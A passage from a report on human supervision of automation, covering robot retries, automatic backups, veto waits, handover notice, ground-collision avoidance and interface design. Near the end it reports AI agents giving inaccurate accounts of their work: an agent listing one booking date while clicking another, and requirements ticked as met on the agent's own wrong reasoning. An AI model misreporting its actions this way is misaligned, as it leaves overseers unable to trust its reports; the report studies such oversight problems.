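When an attempt takes 10 seconds and a success saves the person 40 seconds of work, another attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 25 per cent. The robot should therefore try three times and then call the person. Basing the limit on the 76 per cent success rate of first attempts would be a mistake, because that rate is a poor guide to the robot's chances with objects it has already failed on twice.

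Retrying also depends on the robot detecting its failures. Suppose a robot fails at 20 per cent of its attempts, always for temporary reasons, and a detector catches 95 per cent of the failures, roughly what White and colleagues found in their pilot. Even with unlimited retries, about 1.2 per cent of jobs will end in an undetected failure. Only a better detector or a person who checks the result can lower that figure.

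Some attempts can also do serious damage. Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin discuss robots that sort radioactive waste inside gloveboxes, which are sealed cabinets for handling dangerous material. The robot may have a protective sleeve. If it grips a sharp object badly, the object can cut the sleeve, expose the robot's insides to radiation or even breach the containment. Elsewhere, the same bad grip might only scratch the robot. In a glovebox, it may well be better to spend a few minutes of a person's time than to let the robot try again blindly.

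### When the action cannot be undone

Once an aircraft has fired the wrong weapon, the error can't be corrected. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013), 12 pilots flew a simulator along a marked path, reset warning lights and gauges when they changed, and attacked ground targets. The pilots always did the flying and monitoring themselves. In one trial, the computer found the target and chose the weapon, but the pilot decided whether to release it. In another, the computer also released the weapon.

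In both trials, the computer chose the wrong weapon for the last of the six targets. Pilots who kept control of the release could catch the error before firing. Under full automation, pilots who noticed the error could not correct it and could only report it afterwards, when the experimenter asked how many targets the system had destroyed correctly. Pilots missed the error only once under full automation, but they knew the question was coming and saw only one target a minute. Pilots on a long, uneventful flight would probably miss more errors.

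Hancock recommends that pilots keep the release, but the measurements give that advice only modest support. Pilots responded to the lights and gauges in 3.28 seconds on average when they kept the release and 3.81 seconds under full automation, but they followed the flight path more accurately under full automation. Both differences were only just statistically significant. Neither shows how well pilots stopped a wrong weapon, because the experiment could not compare performance on the targets between the two arrangements.

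Hancock had also expected pilots to find full automation harder, because they would be responsible for a weapon they didn't control, but their ratings of workload and mood showed no such effect. The better argument for his recommendation is that a check before the weapon's release is the last chance to prevent harm. The check is worth a small loss in flying accuracy if the pilot has enough time to do it properly. With too little time, the pilot presses the button out of habit instead of checking.

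### How strong the evidence is for each condition

None of the four experiments varied how long people had to correct an error, although the time left to act is the condition that matters most in the calculation. The case for automatic correction when time is very short therefore rests on the measured response delays and on models such as Inagaki's. In *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999) investigated whether people would trust automation that can take over the decision when time is critical. They regarded such automation as necessary for safety. Their trust ratings are evidence about whether operators will accept the arrangement, but not about whether it corrects more errors.

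There is better evidence for letting automation detect errors that have a clear physical sign. Goal tracking saved the valve operators 56 seconds with hardly any other change to the task, and a single camera detected nearly all of the failed grasps in the cup-stacking pilot. Strain on a wrist and the height of a cup are easy to measure, but a clean grasp of the wrong object gives no such sign.

Two contradictory commands can be an equally clear sign of an error. Inagaki gives the example of a Boeing 757 that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilots had extended the speed brake, which slows the aircraft, to descend. After a ground proximity warning, they began to climb at full thrust but left the brake out. Inagaki argues that a mechanism that retracted the brake automatically could have prevented the crash, since it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting full thrust and the speed brake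 at once. A computer can recognise this kind of error without understanding the whole situation. However, the pilots made the error in this case, not the automation, and one accident cannot show how often such a mechanism would act wrongly.

The evidence on ease of reversal is mostly about people's preferences. Lin and colleagues' participants were more tolerant of errors that took little effort to fix, and White and colleagues' participants accepted a robot that failed almost half of its grasps when they could tell it to try again. Neither team compared reversible and irreversible forms of the same error. There is a strong logical argument for checking beforehand when an error would be irreversible, but Hancock's experiment included only one such error per pilot in each automated trial.

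Whether retries work depends on how often a failure repeats, which differed between the experiments. Retrying suited the randomly planted errors in the cup-stacking task and the clumsy attempts at the valves, but it could not have helped a robot that was lost. A designer can measure this on a prototype, without recruiting participants, by letting the robot try again after each failure and recording how often the second attempt succeeds. If second attempts succeed about as often as first ones, the failures are mostly chance and the robot can handle them by retrying. If they succeed much less often, someone has to find the cause.

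## Letting one correct when the other has not

A robot that tries three times and then calls for help puts the automation first and the person second. A designer can also put the person first, and in either case must decide when the second one steps in. With automatic backup or a veto, the automation acts at the end of a waiting period unless the person has already acted or objected. Alternatively, the automation can detect that it will soon be unable to cope and give the person notice to take over.

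### What a backup adds

In the earlier worked example, a person with ten seconds to respond and the automation each left 24 per cent of errors uncorrected. If the automation tries to correct every error the person has failed to correct, and the two fail independently, about 6 per cent of errors (0.24 × 0.24) remain uncorrected.

Independence means that the automation does as well on the errors that the person failed to correct as on all the others. This is often untrue, because the same conditions can make an error hard for both. Suppose that a fifth of the errors happen in poor light, where the person and the robot's camera each fail on 80 per cent, and that each fails on 10 per cent of the rest (invented figures). Each still fails on 24 per cent overall. But even if their failures are independent within each group, both fail on 64 per cent of the errors in poor light and 1 per cent of the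 others. That makes 13.6 per cent of all errors, more than twice as many as the simple multiplication suggests. The correct formula is

P(both fail) = P(person fails) × P(automation fails, given that the person has failed).

To estimate the last factor, the designer has to run the automation on errors that people failed to correct in trials, because its success rate on errors in general can be far too high an estimate.

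The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulls a fighter aircraft up shortly before it would hit the ground. It works as a backup partly because some causes of pilot failure, such as the forces that make a pilot faint, do not affect a computer. Popular Science's *AGCAS technology saves pilots lives* describes two F-16 pilots who passed out over Nevada about six months apart, and in both cases the software recovered the aircraft. A faulty sensor, however, can affect both the pilot and the system. According to the FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS introduction*, a system of this kind switches itself off if it cannot verify which way up the aircraft is. If the pilot's attitude indicator uses the same sensor, the backup switches off just when the pilot is most likely to be misled.

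A backup can also change the person's behaviour. Someone who knows that the automation will step in may respond later or not at all. With the figures above and independent failures, a person who stopped correcting altogether would leave 24 per cent of errors uncorrected, no more than before the backup arrived. But suppose that the backup fails on 40 per cent of errors. Once the person leaves more than 60 per cent to it, the two together do worse than the person did alone. More generally, a backup does harm if

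*q*(person, with backup) × *q*(automation) > *q*(person, without backup),

where *q* is the share of errors that each fails to correct.

### Players who let the software go first

*Timing Within Human-Agent Interaction and its Effects on Team Performance* (Goodman, Miller and colleagues, 2016) studied how people share work with a software backup in Space Navigator, a tablet game that resembles air traffic control. A new spaceship appeared every 2 seconds, or 150 in a five-minute game. The player drew a line with a finger to send each ship to the planet of its colour. Ships earned points by reaching their planets or passing through bonuses, and lost points by colliding or crossing no-fly zones. If a ship still had no route after 2 seconds on the screen, a software agent drew a straight line to the right planet. The agent ignored other ships, bonuses and no-fly zones, but the player could redraw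 any route.

The 36 volunteers played without an agent and with three kinds of agent. Goodman and colleagues analysed the games without an agent and those with the straight-line agent. They expected players to keep drawing most of the routes and to leave the agent only the ships they had no time for.

| Average per game | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| First routes drawn by the player | 126 | 23 |
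| Routes redrawn by the player | 22 | 44 |
| Score | 5,802 | 8,043 |

With the short wait, players shifted from drawing first routes to correcting the agent's. They drew less than a fifth as many first routes, redrew twice as many, and scored 39 per cent more. They needed 2.6 seconds per ship on average, so most could not keep up with the arrivals alone, and the agent usually acted before they did. The 2.6 seconds is a rough figure, since at that pace a player could have routed only 115 ships, and the players routed 126.

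This was a sensible way to play because the agent's mistakes were predictable and easy to see, and a player who left the first routes to it had time to fix them. The experiment shows that a backup can greatly change a person's job when it acts faster than the person does. It does not show that a pilot or plant operator would leave errors to a backup just as readily, because a ship without a route was unfinished work, not an error.

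The experiment tested only one waiting period. To predict the effect of others, Goodman and colleagues built a computer simulation of the game and ran it 100 times for each of six waits between 0.1 and 11.6 seconds. The simulated players drew between 2 and 20 per cent of the first routes when the agent was about as fast as a person or faster, and between 50 and 95 per cent when it waited 5.6 seconds or more. The score fell as the wait grew. But the simulated shift from agent to player is largely the result of an assumption. The researchers had no data on how reliance depends on the wait, so they assumed that each extra second made the agent about 11 percentage points less likely to draw the first route.

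Goodman (2016), in *Understanding Effects of Autonomous Agent Timing on Human-Agent Teams*, a master's thesis, then tested the prediction on 20 people, who each played three games at each of five waits. The result was close to the simulation:

- With a wait of 2.6 seconds, the agent drew 86 per cent of the first routes.
- With 5.6 seconds, players drew slightly more of them than the agent did.
- With 8.6 or 11.6 seconds, players drew nearly all of them.

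The score fell by about 247 points for each second of waiting, up to 8.6 seconds, and then levelled off. Players also reported a higher workload as the wait grew from 0.1 to 5.6 seconds.

A few players preferred to do without the agent and drew about half of the first routes themselves at 2.6 seconds. Even these players got their two best scores when the agent was quickest. Players also tended to leave more routes to the agent as the session went on, drawing 10 to 15 more per game themselves in the first two blocks than in the last three. The trend was not statistically significant, but it is consistent with people learning to wait for a backup.

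### Should the wait vary with the workload?

Later experiments used the same game. *Analysis of Human and Agent Characteristics on Human-Agent Team Performance and Trust* (Hillesheim, 2017) found that the agent's reliability significantly affected the team's performance. *Variable Timing Effects on Performance and Behavior within Human-Machine Teams* (Harris) found that the agent's timing did not significantly affect performance, although workload changed significantly.

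In *Identifying a Possible Function for Artificial Agent Adaptation*, Canzonetta and Miller (2019) varied both the wait and the rate at which ships appeared for 14 players. The ship rate strongly affected performance and workload, whereas the wait mainly affected how many routes players drew. Goodman had kept the ship rate constant, so no other variable could obscure the effect of the wait in that experiment.

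These findings suggest that the agent should step in early when work arrives quickly, and wait longer when it arrives slowly so that the person stays involved. Canzonetta (2019) tested this with 32 people in *Assessing Artificial Agent Response Time Effects on Human-Agent Teams*. One agent always waited 2.6 seconds. The other waited about 1.1 seconds when ships came every 1.8 seconds, 2.5 seconds when they came every 2.6, and 6.1 seconds when they came every 3.4.

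Over the whole game, the variable wait did not raise the score, and players found it more work. It helped when ships came fast. When they came slowly, players drew more routes themselves but scored slightly lower than with the fixed wait. Twenty-five of the 32 players preferred the fixed wait, and 13 of those described the agent that used it as predictable or consistent.

Half of the players had received an explanation of the variable wait beforehand. They liked it no better and scored lower overall than the other players. Canzonetta points out that the explanation did not tell them exactly when the agent would act, so they had to infer this during play from how fast the ships were coming. Yu et al. (2017), in *Effects of timing on users’ agency during mixed-Initiative interaction*, likewise concluded from two experiments that a predictable rhythm is likely to help when a person and software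 can each initiate actions. A designer should therefore start with a fixed wait, and vary it only if errors do the most damage during the busiest periods.

### Waiting until the last moment

A quick agent did better in Space Navigator because any time without a route was wasted. But many errors do no harm until a definite moment, such as when an aircraft reaches the ground, so the automation should wait almost as long as it can before correcting them. Let *A* be the last moment at which it can begin a correction that still works. If the waiting period runs past *A*, the backup is useless. If it ends much earlier, the person loses the chance to correct errors that the automation may then fail to fix.

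In the worked example, suppose the automation's correction takes so long that it has to begin after 5 seconds, and the person can do nothing after that. The person will have failed to respond to 64 per cent of the errors by then, and about 15 per cent will remain uncorrected even if the failures are independent. The 6 per cent figure applies only if the automation can wait the full 10 seconds. A fast backup is therefore valuable even if it is no more reliable than a slow one, because it leaves the person more time to respond.

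Auto GCAS follows this rule closely. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map and, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*, begins its recovery "at the last instant". It rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot.

The developers had to make sure that this moment would not come too early for pilots who fly low on purpose. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how test pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up when they reached their own limit of comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The developers used these flights to work out the point after which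 pilots would no longer consider an automatic recovery a nuisance. The system has to act between that point and the last one at which the hardest possible pull-up would just clear the ground, an interval called the "nuisance budget". Time is a better measure of nuisance than height above the ground, which earlier researchers had used, and Lyons and colleagues report that a single equation roughly fits all aircraft.

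Aviation Today (2018) reports that, in testing, 1.5 seconds was the latest an alert pilot could act and still prevent the crash. A pilot who has done nothing by then is probably too late.

An invented example shows why the wait makes this inference safe. Suppose that in one of every 1,000 dives towards the ground the pilot is unconscious or disoriented and will not pull up. If the system stepped in when 5 per cent of fit pilots had not yet pulled up, only about 2 per cent of its interventions would be necessary. If it waited until only one fit pilot in 10,000 had not yet pulled up, 91 per cent would be. The longer wait provides more evidence that the pilot will not respond, even if it provides no new information about the terrain.

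This reasoning fails when the person has seen the warning, judged it false and chosen not to act. The automation cannot distinguish that person from one who is asleep unless the person can dismiss the warning.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014, and EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s. These counts, which come partly from the manufacturer, do not show how often the system failed or stepped in needlessly. Still, it is hard to see how an unconscious pilot would have recovered without it.

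Warnings alone have been less effective. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a report sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration, state that light aircraft still fly into the ground unacceptably often even when they carry a terrain warning system. They propose automatic recovery for these aircraft too. An experimental version had a low rate of needless interventions during 61.3 hours of test flights. That is a short trial for a system that should almost never act, because even with no needless interventions in that time, the true rate could be as high as one every 20 hours.

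Automatic emergency braking leaves the driver very little time to respond. UN Regulation 152, the international rule for these systems in passenger cars, requires a warning at least 0.8 seconds before the brakes come on, if the system can detect the coming collision that early. With the invented response times from the earlier braking example, a median of 1.5 seconds and a log-spread of 0.4, only about 6 per cent of drivers would respond within 0.8 seconds. So the designer cannot treat the warning as the driver's first chance to brake and multiply the driver's failure rate by the system's. The driver's real chance comes before the warning, when an attentive driver sees the car in front slow down.

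### Acting unless the person objects

In a veto arrangement, the waiting period exists to catch wrong corrections. Each extra second gives the person more time to object but also delays the corrections that were right.

Let *g* be the share of proposed corrections that are wrong, *k* the harm that a wrong one does, and *c* the harm from each second by which a right one is late. If people veto a share *V*(*w*) of the wrong corrections within a wait of *w* seconds, the average loss per proposal is

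(1 − *g*) × *c* × *w* + *g* × *k* × (1 − *V*(*w*)).

Suppose that one proposal in ten is wrong and that people object to four-fifths of the wrong ones, after a median of 5 seconds with a log-spread of 0.6. The table gives the loss, measured in seconds of delay to a right correction. All figures are invented.

| Wait | Wrong corrections vetoed | Loss if a wrong one costs as much as 100 s of delay | Loss if it costs as much as 300 s |
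|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0% | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| 5 s | 40% | 10.5 | 22.5 |
| 10 s | 70% | 12.0 | 18.0 |
| 20 s | 79% | 20.1 | 24.3 |

If a wrong correction does only moderate harm, it is best not to wait at all, and the person may as well learn of the correction afterwards. If it does three times as much harm, ten seconds is the best of the four waits. Doubling the wait to twenty seconds catches few additional mistakes, because the person will never object to most of those that remain. The designer could shorten the wait by adding a button that approves the correction at once, although a hurried supervisor may start pressing it without looking.

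The formula applies only while there is still time to act. If the correction must begin within 6 seconds to work, waiting 10 seconds for a veto makes it too late.

With a veto, the automation also goes ahead whenever the supervisor doesn't object, even if the supervisor is out of the room. If the designer requires approval instead, an absent supervisor blocks every correction, right or wrong. The better choice depends on whether an unreviewed correction or a blocked one does more harm. A blocked correction is probably worse when coolant has to stop flowing, as in Inagaki's simulated nuclear emergency. But the lack of an objection is a poor reason to release a weapon.

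### Handing over with notice

When the automation signals a person to take over, it must be able to carry on until they do, and it needs something safe to do if they don't. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep to their lane by themselves on motorways. Under the text that took effect in 2021, the car must keep driving after it signals the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car begins slowing to a stop, but no sooner than ten seconds after the signal. After a severe failure, it may begin at once. If the point where the driver must take over is known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the car must signal early enough to stop before that point even if the driver never responds.

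That can take a long stretch of road. At 130 kilometres an hour, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds. If it then brakes gently, at 4 metres per second squared, it needs another 163 metres to stop. So it has to detect its limit more than half a kilometre ahead. At 60 kilometres an hour, about 200 metres would be enough.

Ten seconds may be enough for most drivers but too short for some. If drivers take over after a median of 4 seconds with a log-spread of 0.5 (invented figures), the car will begin to stop in 3 per cent of requests. The meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues suggests that the median is a second longer for a driver's first request, which would raise the share to 8 per cent. These figures count drivers as responding when they take control, whether or not they have understood the traffic by then. Bainbridge's plant operators wanted at least a quarter of an hour to get a feel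 for their process.

A longer notice period cannot help with an error that the automation does not detect, such as the drifting steering in the Leeds simulator. Designers therefore need a separate way to handle these silent failures, even in a car that gives long notice of the limits it can detect.

### When both correct at once

People often respond at about the time the automation steps in. In the worked example, the person's first action would fall within half a second of the ten-second mark for about 4 per cent of all errors. The two corrections can then interfere with each other, even if each would be right by itself. If a robot arm is 10 centimetres too far to the left, and the supervisor and the automation each move it 10 centimetres to the right, it ends up 10 centimetres too far to the right.

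A designer can avoid this clash by making each command specify the goal instead of the change. "Go to the red object" has the same effect whether the arm receives it once or twice. The system can also reserve the correction for whoever starts first and show the other that it is under way. Neither solution determines what should happen when the person and the automation have different goals.

The developers of ground-collision avoidance at first let pilots override the recovery at any time, because pilots insisted on final authority over their aircraft, but flight tests changed the developers' minds. NLR's *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto-GCAS on civilian airliners)* quotes NASA engineer Mark Skoog recalling that even the slightest override in the wrong direction sent the aircraft below the minimum altitude. According to EAA's *NASA brings collision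 avoidance system to general aviation* (2018), the system locks the pilot's controls during the recovery and then releases them.

The lock makes sense because the system acts so late that there is no time for a second opinion, and a disoriented pilot's input is likely to be wrong. But the lock also makes a needless recovery more dangerous, because the pilot can switch the whole system off beforehand but cannot stop a recovery once it starts. That danger is one reason to accept the order in which Lyons and colleagues list the system's three design rules: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid the collision.

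Emergency braking leaves the driver more authority. Under UN Regulation 152, the driver can interrupt the braking with a deliberate action, such as pressing the accelerator hard. A driver who does that is at least awake and may have seen a way round the obstacle. But a driver who hits the wrong pedal in a panic could do the same thing, so the designer has to judge which case is more common.

Conflicts are worst when the person has to choose between two sources of advice. The collision-avoidance systems of two converging airliners coordinate their instructions so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. In 2002, an air traffic controller noticed two aircraft on a collision course over Überlingen, Germany, and told one crew to descend. That crew followed the controller instead of their own system's instruction to climb, while the other crew followed their system's instruction to descend.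 The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board. Either correction would probably have worked alone. Aviation authorities have since made clear that the system's instruction takes precedence over the controller's.

On some airliners, the autopilot can fly the instruction itself, which removes the choice and the delay. At a climb rate of 1,500 feet a minute, each second saved adds 25 feet of separation, so a pilot who takes the full five seconds allowed loses 125 feet of separation. For ground-collision avoidance in light aircraft, LeClair and colleagues want to reuse the existing guidance on connecting these systems to the autopilot. They also want the recovery function to be independent of the autopilot's other functions, so that a fault in one does not disable the other or make it act wrongly.

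## Designing the interface around the delay

A backup limits the harm when the supervisor responds too late, but a good interface can make late responses less common. It can shorten the time people take to detect an error, explain it, or choose and carry out a correction. It can also slow or pause the automation to give them more time. Most of these designs can backfire, usually because people rely on them even when the designs are wrong.

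### Alerts and base rates

An alert can help people detect errors sooner, but the designer has to set its threshold, which is how strong the evidence must be to set it off. A lower threshold catches more errors but produces more false alarms. The proportion of alarms that are true also depends on the base rate, the share of actions that are errors.

*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes an experiment in which half of all products were faulty. The better of its two alarm systems had a *d*′ of 2.6, and nine in ten of its alarms were true. Suppose that a designer fits an equally sensitive detector to a robot that errs in only 1 action out of 100. In 10,000 actions, the standard signal detection model gives these results:

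| Threshold | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the experiment | 90 | 10 | 958 | 9% |
| Higher | 61 | 39 | 99 | 38% |
| Highest | 31 | 69 | 10 | 76% |

With the original threshold, the detector still catches 90 per cent of the errors, but more than nine in ten alarms are false because there are now 99 correct actions for every error.

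If missing an error is more than about 29 times as harmful as a false alarm, the lowest of these thresholds is best. If it is less than about 3 times as harmful, the highest is best, and between those ratios the middle one is best. This assumes that the supervisor responds to every alarm. A supervisor who finds that eleven out of twelve alarms are false may well stop hurrying, which would delay the response to real errors too. With the highest threshold, 69 errors remain silent failures, and a supervisor who has come to depend on the alert may notice them even later.

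A set of alerts can interrupt people far more often than any single alert. *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms* simulated alarms for nine symptoms that might get worse after a treatment. Each alarm went off before 10 per cent of treatments, but at least one went off before 35.7 per cent. For nausea, which had a base rate of 9.2 per cent, only 28.5 per cent of the alarms were correct, and they caught 34.5 per cent of the cases. Designers therefore need to limit the total number of alarms as well as the number from each detector.

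### Showing the next action

The sorting arm's software selects an object before the arm moves. If the screen highlights that object one second before the movement starts, the supervisor has an extra second to notice a wrong choice, but every correct reach takes a second longer.

Some evidence for such displays comes from experiments in which people supervised uncrewed aircraft. According to a systematic review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, people understood the situation better when they could see an aircraft's past, present or projected flight path. They also began to avoid hazards sooner when the display showed more about the automation.

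Such a display misleads people if it doesn't match what the automation does. For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people check the work of AI agents that operated websites and other software. The most frequent error was a mismatch between the action the agent listed and the one it carried out. In a travel booking, for example, the list showed a click on 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July. A user who read only the list would have missed the error. The designer should therefore show the result next to the intended action.

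A robot can also show its intention through its movement. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) distinguishes predictable movement, which takes the path an observer would expect if they knew the goal, from legible movement, which lets the observer work out the goal early. A straight reach towards one of two neighbouring objects is predictable but ambiguous. A reach that curves away from the other object is longer but more legible. The measure is

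legibility = ∫ *P*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* / ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *P*(*t*) is the probability that the observer would give to the robot's actual goal after seeing the movement up to time *t*, and *f*(*t*) gives more weight to the early part.

In an invented example that weights every moment equally, a straight reach takes 4 seconds, and the supervisor can't tell which of two objects is the goal for the first 2. Its legibility is 0.75. A curved reach takes 4.5 seconds but makes the goal clear after 0.5, so its legibility is 0.94 and the supervisor can notice a wrong goal 1.5 seconds sooner. If one reach in 50 is wrong, using curved reaches adds 25 seconds of movement per error. Wang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which legible movement conveyed a robot's intention better, but they note that its effects on the feedback people give a robot were largely unexplored.

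### Letting the supervisor feel the commands

Someone steering a machine knows their command before the machine responds, while a supervisor usually sees only the response. In *Embodied Supervision*, Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie (2024) tried to give the supervisor the same early knowledge of the command through touch.

Suppose that a controller moves a cursor towards a target by pushing a joystick in proportion to the remaining distance. If *r* is the target's position, *y* the cursor's position and *K* the strength of the controller's reaction, the command is

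*u* = *K* (*r* − *y*), so *r* = *y* + *u*/*K*.

A supervisor who knows the command *u* as well as the cursor position *y* can work out where the cursor is going, rather than having to assume that it is already close to its target. In a simulation that included a reaction time, adding the command reduced the typical error in the estimated target position by about 30 per cent.

Gilbert and colleagues then tested ten people. An experimenter, standing in for the automation, used a joystick to make a cursor follow one of three moving targets and occasionally switched targets. Each participant saw all three targets and pressed a key to show which one the cursor was following.

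| Participant's access to the commands | Time with the correct target selected | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6% | 0.61 s |
| Saw a linked joystick move | 84.7% | 0.56 s |
| Rested a hand on the linked joystick | 88.3% | 0.49 s |

The only significant difference reported was in accuracy, between feeling the joystick and seeing it. The experiment therefore does not show that feeling the commands is better than having no access to them. There may still be a benefit, because the experimenter followed the targets less accurately when the joysticks were linked, which made the participant's task harder. But a gain of about a tenth of a second would matter only when there is very little time to respond, as in the most severe steering failures in the Leeds simulator.

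Some participants ignored the visible joystick, and others found it distracting. Adding information to a display can therefore make supervision worse. The participants also knew that the target would keep changing, so their results are weak evidence of how a supervisor would respond after waiting hours for an error.

### When a convincing cue is wrong

A cue that tells the supervisor where to look saves time, but it can also discourage checking. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, asked 56 students to find an object in a room that contained 48 similar ones. They studied a picture of the target for five seconds, then searched for it while wearing a headset that could add images to their view of the room. They either had no help or one of three cues:

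- a green arrow that pointed to the object;
- a small map with the object marked;
- a picture of the object that stayed in view.

Without help, people have to inspect the objects one by one until they find the target. With *n* other objects, *T* seconds to inspect each one, and *a* seconds to confirm and select the target, the search takes about *a* + *nT*/2 seconds. With a correct arrow, it takes only *a* + *T* seconds. The arrow was the fastest of the three cues, while the picture made people slower than no cue.

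For half of the participants, the cue was wrong in 17 per cent of searches. The arrow then pointed to an object that resembled the target but differed in features such as colour and shape, and the correct response was to report that the target was missing. Accuracy fell from 89 per cent with a correct arrow to 13 per cent with a wrong one, and from 80 to 43 per cent with the picture. These participants had been warned that the cues might be unreliable. The figures for wrong cues are rough because each person saw only two wrong cues of each kind.

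Warden and colleagues think the picture encouraged people to compare it carefully with the object they had found, while people with the arrow had to rely on memory. A designer could try showing both, though the experiment did not test that combination.

When cues are wrong in 17 per cent of searches, overall accuracy is still 76 per cent with the arrow, compared with 74 per cent with the picture and about 65 per cent with no help. If people behaved the same way, the picture would be more accurate than the arrow once about 23 per cent of cues were wrong. But if a wrong cue is likely to coincide with a dangerous error, the designer should look at the 13 per cent figure instead of the average. Cues can also draw attention away from everything else. Warden and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which headset cues made people worse at noticing other, more important threats.

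### Displays that help explain an error

Bainbridge's leaking tank is hard to diagnose because the controller keeps the level normal by opening the inlet valve further. Suppose, for example, the valve is usually 40 per cent open and a growing leak makes the controller open it by another 2 percentage points a minute. The level does not start to fall until the valve is fully open, after 30 minutes. If the display shows the valve's opening next to its usual range and its maximum, the operator can see after 5 minutes that the valve is unusually far open, at 50 per cent, and how much further it can open. The display should also show the outflow, because the valve also opens further when the plant uses more water.

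Researchers call a display transparent if it shows what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. The review by van de Merwe and colleagues covers 17 experiments on such displays, and the response times it reports are mixed:

| Task | Effect of more transparency on response time |
|---|---|
| Responding to upsets in a simulated nuclear plant | Faster |
| Steering uncrewed aircraft away from hazards | Faster |
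| Judging plans for a joint helicopter and drone mission | Faster |
| Judging plans for defending a military base with uncrewed vehicles | No clear effect |
| Judging plans for several uncrewed vehicles | Slower |

The first two rows are closest to the response delay this report covers, because people had to respond to a problem. In the other rows, people judged a proposal, which may take longer when there is more to read. Van de Merwe and colleagues also note that 12 of the 17 experiments used people who were not experts in the work.

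The nuclear experiments, by Skraaning and Jamieson, used licensed operators and suggest that the position of information matters. In the first two, operators had several aids, including displays that showed automatic activity next to the components it affected. They responded faster, noticed more problems and found the work less demanding. In the third, an automatic system ran the whole plant, and two separate displays listed its current and past actions. Operators with these displays noticed fewer problems and checked the plant less often than those without them. The separate displays may have drawn their attention away from the plant. But the third experiment also used a different kind of automation, so it cannot show that position alone caused the worse results.

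AI agents often explain their steps in long text records called traces. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they sometimes skipped an agent's displayed reasoning because reading it took too much time or attention. Better layouts can help people find information faster. *AgentGUI* (2026) reports that, in a test with eight people, a new display saved 59 seconds on questions about where an agent had spent its time and 74 seconds on questions about what it had produced.

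Finding information sooner does not always help people catch errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to judge whether an agent's answers were right, using the usual trace for half of the answers and a redesigned one for the rest. The new version listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. When people correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds with the new version and 271 with the old one. But the published averages imply that they accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each version. They were also more confident in those mistakes with the new version, giving ratings of 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6.

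The green ticks next to the requirements may be part of the reason. The researchers based them on the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement that the agent had wrongly recorded as met still got a tick. Designers should base such marks on an independent check where possible, and leave them out otherwise.

Some interfaces explain too little. The master's thesis *Cosmic Trouble Shooting* (Filthaut, 2023) studied how astronauts could control a robot on Mars from orbit. When the robot could not find a plan, it stood still for several seconds and then displayed a message such as "Error Message: None". Asking Earth for help could take up to 45 minutes. Filthaut designed a page that guided the astronaut through the likely causes. People who tested it reported a lower workload, though this does not prove that they found the cause sooner.

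### Recommending what to do

A supervisor with a correct diagnosis must still choose a remedy. In *A Tale of Two Suggestions*, Banerjee, Gombolay and Chernova compared diagnoses with recommended actions in an online experiment with 200 people. A robot was supposed to fetch a cup and take it to a couch but had run into a problem, such as the cup being in another room or hidden behind a jug. Participants chose from 17 actions and watched a video of the robot carrying out each choice. They had up to 20 attempts to complete the task.

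Each participant received three suggested diagnoses, three recommended actions, both, or no help. Recommended actions multiplied the odds of success by about 6.6 compared with no help, but this estimate is very uncertain (plausible range 1.3 to 29). Diagnoses alone helped people identify the problem but had no clear effect on whether they solved it. People can follow a good recommendation without understanding the cause, which may explain the difference.

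The suggestions were always correct for some participants and wrong about 10 or 20 per cent of the time for others. The 10 per cent group did worst. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that this group trusted the advice too much because it was nearly always right. However, the 10 per cent group received wrong suggestions on the 2nd and 12th actions, and the 20 per cent group on the 2nd, 5th, 12th and 15th. Anyone who solved the problem in four actions saw one wrong set of suggestions out of four in either group, so the difference between the two levels may be less meaningful than it looks.

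Banerjee and colleagues recommend showing both a diagnosis and a recommended action, because the diagnosis may help people notice that the action is wrong. The data provide some support for this but do not establish it. Most participants were new to robots, and experts might benefit more from a diagnosis. The experiment mainly measured whether people succeeded within 20 actions, so it does not show how many seconds a recommendation saves.

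### Making the correction quick

A supervisor who knows what to do may still be slow to do it. A single-step undo removes the need to work out how to restore the previous state. It also lets the supervisor act on a suspicion, because undoing a correct action does little harm if the automation can repeat it.

For AI agents, undoing a step can mean returning to an earlier point in the work. The tool in *From Watching to Steering* (2026) lets a user start a new branch from a chosen step and add an instruction. In one example, the user reminded the agent to settle the details of a web page's design before building it. Branching lets the user avoid restarting the whole task, but it works only for steps whose effects the system can reverse, which excludes steps such as sending an email.

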